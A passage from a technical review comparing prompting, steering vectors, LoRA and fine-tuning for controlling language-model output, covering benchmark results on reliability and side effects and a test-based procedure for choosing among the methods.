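All these sums are small compared with the pay of the person who sets up the method. At a million requests, saving the cost of a short instruction is rarely a good reason to fine-tune a model. It is a better reason with billions of requests or instructions several pages long.

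### Switching methods off and combining concepts

A prompt or a steering vector can apply to one request and not the next, so a single copy of the model can serve customers who want different things. A LoRA adapter can also be removed, but merging it into the weights to avoid delay ties that copy to one task. Full fine-tuning is the hardest to undo, because the user must restore a saved copy of the original model.

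Combining concepts is harder. Ten concepts can form 1,023 different combinations, far too many to train a model for each, and Ostermann and colleagues note that separately trained LoRA adapters don't combine cleanly. Ten steering vectors can in principle produce every combination by addition, but the vectors interfere with each other unless they are at right angles. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$, then adding both at strength $\alpha$ moves the activation along $v_1$ by

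$$\alpha\, v_1 \cdot (v_1 + v_2) = \alpha(1 + c)$$

The push along each vector is 50% stronger than intended when $c = 0.5$, which may make the text repetitive, and half as strong as intended when $c = -0.5$. Strengths that work separately therefore need testing again in combination. Similarly, models follow each rule in a prompt less reliably as the number of rules grows.

### Reliability across inputs and concepts

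In 2024, Tan and colleagues reported that some steering vectors fail on some inputs and have the opposite of the intended effect on others. An average can hide these reversals. If a vector raises the probability of the wanted behaviour by 20 percentage points on 70% of inputs and lowers it by 10 points on the other 30%, the average gain is still 11 points. Tests should therefore also count the inputs on which the vector makes the wanted behaviour less likely.

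Reliability also depends on how specific the concept is. SteerEval, the benchmark in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (March 2026), has 72 concepts in three domains, divided equally among broad concepts, manners of expression and exact wording. Each concept has 70 questions for training, 5 for choosing the steering strength and 30 for testing. Every question comes with one answer that expresses the concept and one that doesn't, worded as similarly as possible. The researchers also rewrote the questions so they wouldn't hint at the concept.

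On Gemma-2-9B, DiffMean matched prompting for broad concepts and failed at exact wording. The pattern was the same on the other two models, and their results also show how much a few examples improve a prompt. Each cell gives the overall score from 0 to 4, averaged over the three domains, for Qwen2.5-7B and then Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Broad concept | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no examples | 2.75 / 2.85 | 2.84 / 3.12 | 3.11 / 2.72 |
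| Prompting, three examples | 3.08 / 3.33 | 3.36 / 3.50 | 3.27 / 3.21 |
| DiffMean | 2.69 / 2.68 | 2.70 / 2.83 | 0.14 / 0.16 |
| RePS | 2.79 / 2.87 | 2.74 / 2.78 | 1.01 / 1.00 |

Without examples, prompting and steering are about equally good at broad concepts. With three examples, prompting leads RePS by about 0.3 on Qwen and 0.5 on Llama. The comparison is fair because the examples come from the same training data that the steering methods use. However, they make every request longer. Adding more examples brought little further benefit for broad concepts and sometimes made exact wording worse.

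SteerEval tests only single requests, but many applications involve long conversations. Xenos and colleagues report that existing steering methods drift over several turns, while a system prompt keeps working. Their method did as well as the system prompt. It strips the steering vector of variation the concept shares with other concepts, such as an incidental topic or writing style.

### Using a prompt and a vector together

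Prompting and steering can also support each other. *Steer Like the LLM* tests combinations of the two on twelve types of formatting instruction, such as requesting a certain number of sections. One of the steering methods, from Stolfo and colleagues (2025), computes a difference in means at one layer and adjusts the steering strength at each token so that the activation reaches the level typical of answers that follow the instruction.

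Each cell shows the percentage of instructions followed, then a coherence rating out of 100.

| Model | Neither | Prompt | Constant vector | Prompt and constant vector | Prompt and Stolfo method | Prompt and PSR at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 11.9 / 92.4 | 72.5 / 84.6 | 11.6 / 91.6 | 78.9 / 83.2 | 81.7 / 79.3 | 89.8 / 82.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.6 / 94.3 | 66.8 / 88.6 | 10.7 / 94.5 | 74.2 / 87.1 | 79.0 / 84.0 | 83.2 / 84.5 |
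| Mistral-7B | 6.8 / 90.5 | 61.8 / 81.5 | 19.0 / 89.2 | 77.6 / 77.3 | 62.5 / 80.6 | 85.5 / 75.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.4 / 96.6 | 85.7 / 94.8 | 13.4 / 96.7 | 91.5 / 94.3 | 88.7 / 94.6 | 93.1 / 94.6 |

(The results for the Stolfo method come from a rerun of its code. The originally published accuracies were 78.6, 76.1, 63.7 and 86.6.)

Using PSR at one layer in addition to the prompt raised accuracy by 7 to 24 points and lowered coherence by 0.2 to 6 points. Prompting alone also lowered coherence, by about 8 points on Phi-3-mini, so some of the loss probably comes from following awkward formatting instructions rather than from steering.

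The constant vector alone had almost no effect on three of the models, but it added 6 to 7 points when combined with a prompt. The prompt can supply details that a vector can't, such as the number of sections, and the vector may then help the model succeed in cases where it would have narrowly failed. A vector that has little effect without a prompt may therefore be worth trying with one.

More steering can make results worse. With a prompt and constant vectors at every layer, Gemma-2-9B followed 85.2% of the instructions, slightly fewer than with the prompt alone. Phi-3-mini followed 89.3% with the same combination, but coherence fell by more than 9 points. Combining the methods also requires processing the instruction's tokens and access to activations.

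### Side effects outside the concept

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured how steering against one fault changes a model's other behaviour. They tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their targets included social bias and hallucination, which here means claims that contradict the supplied text or have no basis. If $y_d$ is the original score on test $d$ and $y'_d$ the score with steering, the side effect over $n$ unrelated tests is

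$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}(y'_d - y_d)^2}$$

Squaring the changes gives large ones more weight. Changes of 1, 1 and 10 percentage points give a value of about 5.8, while their plain average is 4. The measure also counts improvements as side effects, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse.

Steering against bias closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, perhaps because the models already did well without it. The results for hallucination varied widely. Two of the methods improved Llama's accuracy on factual questions by roughly half, but steering hardly improved Gemma's or Qwen's.

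Reasoning scores changed by less than two points on average. The largest side effects were on social behaviour, such as sycophancy, and on moral and political judgments. Steering the models away from contradicting the supplied text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. An intervention that is safe on one model therefore may not be safe on another.

Siu and colleagues also tried two ways to limit side effects. The first was to reject any setting that changed the next-token probabilities too much on ordinary requests. Without this check, side effects often more than doubled. The second, conditional steering, applies the vector only when the activations on a prompt resemble those on a set of relevant examples. This worked well for hallucination but less well for bias, because the bias questions resembled ordinary requests and the vector was often applied when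 it shouldn't have been.

Fine-tuning has side effects too. Yang and colleagues compared the methods on Gemma-2-2B and got the results below. Concept gain and relevance loss are changes from the unmodified model, in points on the 0-to-2 scale. The last column shows the improvement in the overall score in four other languages as a share of the improvement in English.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Improvement kept |
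|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 98% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
| Full fine-tuning (13 concepts) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 68% |
| PSR at every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 57% |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |

LoRA adds slightly more of the concept than the better prompt but loses nearly three times as much relevance. The fixed template loses as much relevance as LoRA, so a poorly worded prompt also has side effects. In English, full fine-tuning loses more relevance than any other method in the table, although its results cover only 13 concepts. In the other languages, RePS loses the most.

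Applying PSR at every layer adds the most of the concept, but it also lowers scores on Yang and colleagues' eleven measures of side effects by an average of 11 percentage points on this model and 12 on Gemma-2-9B. Very weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores, but reversing the vector removed the improvement or turned it into a decline. This suggests that the side effects depend on what else the vector contains, not just on how much steering disturbs the model.

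Fine-tuning can also weaken a chat model's safety training. Siu and colleagues cite studies from 2024 in which fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety made models more toxic, less fair or less safe overall. A company that fine-tunes a chat model to mention a product should therefore repeat its safety tests, even if the training data seem harmless.

### A procedure for choosing

Ostermann and colleagues recommend changing the weights for permanent, general changes, prompting for quick or exploratory ones, and steering for temporary or conditional ones. This is a sensible starting point, but it is based on the methods' properties rather than how well they perform. A prompt is as easy to remove as steering, so wanting a temporary change is a poor reason to steer if prompting works better.

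A procedure based on test results would go as follows:

1. Collect at least 200 realistic requests. Include some where the concept should appear, some where it shouldn't, and some that are deliberately difficult. Keep half of them for the final test.
2. Write several explicit instructions and compare them, then add about three examples to the best one. Use this prompt if it passes the test.
3. If it fails, read the failures. If the model often ignores the instruction, try LoRA. If it follows the instruction most of the time and activations are accessible, add a steering vector to the prompt. If the problem is a required or forbidden word, check the output with an ordinary program.
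4. Compare the new method with the best prompt on concept, relevance and fluency separately. Then test knowledge, sycophancy and safety, and every language that users are likely to write in.
5. Switch only if the new method fixes the failures without creating worse ones.

With 100 requests in the final test, a success rate of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better. The limits in the following cases are examples, and the right limits depend on how much harm a failure does.

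### A hosted model that must bring up a product

Suppose a shop wants its assistant to mention a new rain jacket, and the assistant runs on a hosted model that accepts only text. The first method to try is an explicit instruction to mention the jacket when a customer asks about outdoor clothing or wet weather. A role such as "You are an expert on rain jackets" would be too indirect.

The test should use real customer questions, including complaints and refund requests where advertising would be out of place. Three examples are worth adding to the prompt, including one where the right answer doesn't mention the jacket.

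The shop should consider fine-tuning if the best prompt still leaves out the jacket in more than 10% of the answers where it would be suitable, or mentions it in more than 5% of those where it wouldn't. The training data would then need both answers that mention the jacket and answers that leave it out. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned only on answers containing the concept, which suits *AXBENCH* but could teach this assistant to promote the jacket to a customer whose parcel is lost. If the provider doesn't offer fine-tuning, the remaining option is to use a different model.

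### An open base model that must write on one topic

For a base model that should write only about gardening, LoRA is the best method to try first, because the change is permanent and the model has not been trained to follow instructions. On the lightly tuned Pythia model, LoRA's concept score was about twice that of prompting. Several hundred texts about gardening are probably enough if they are in the style the user wants.

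The user should compare the LoRA model with a model given a short prompt such as "You are a chatbot that specializes in gardening", similar to the templates Macocco and colleagues used. Both models should continue the same hundred openings, none of which mentions gardening. A judge can rate concept, relevance and fluency, and a person should check some of the texts for copied style.

If the prompt comes within about five percentage points of LoRA on the share of texts about gardening, and its texts read at least as well, the user can drop the adapter. If LoRA works but the project grows to hundreds of topics that users turn on and off, trained vectors at every layer are worth testing because they take much less storage than LoRA adapters. Simple averages of activations are a poor choice here because they tend to make a base model's text repetitive.

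### An open chat model that must stay civil under provocation

In this case, steering is the most likely to be useful, because it reduced toxicity more than simple prompts did in several comparisons. The user should still try an instruction first, because it takes little effort and the toxicity experiments don't show how much the steering methods reduce text quality. The instruction should describe polite behaviour instead of listing forbidden kinds of abuse, and the user should test several versions.

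Toxic replies may be rare, so this test needs more prompts than the others. If 1% of replies are toxic, there is a 13% chance that 200 provocations will produce no toxic replies. If 1,000 provocations produce none, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. The provocations should include insults, long hostile conversations and attempts to override the instruction. The judge also has to rate relevance and fluency, since an empty or repetitive reply isn't a success.

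If more than five replies in 1,000 are toxic, the user should keep the instruction and add steering, for example with AurA, which has no strength setting to tune. The combination is worth keeping if it brings toxicity below the limit without making replies to ordinary requests noticeably less relevant or fluent. If ordinary replies get worse, conditional steering could limit the change to hostile conversations. If replies to provocations become incoherent, LoRA trained on provocations paired with civil, useful replies is the better alternative.
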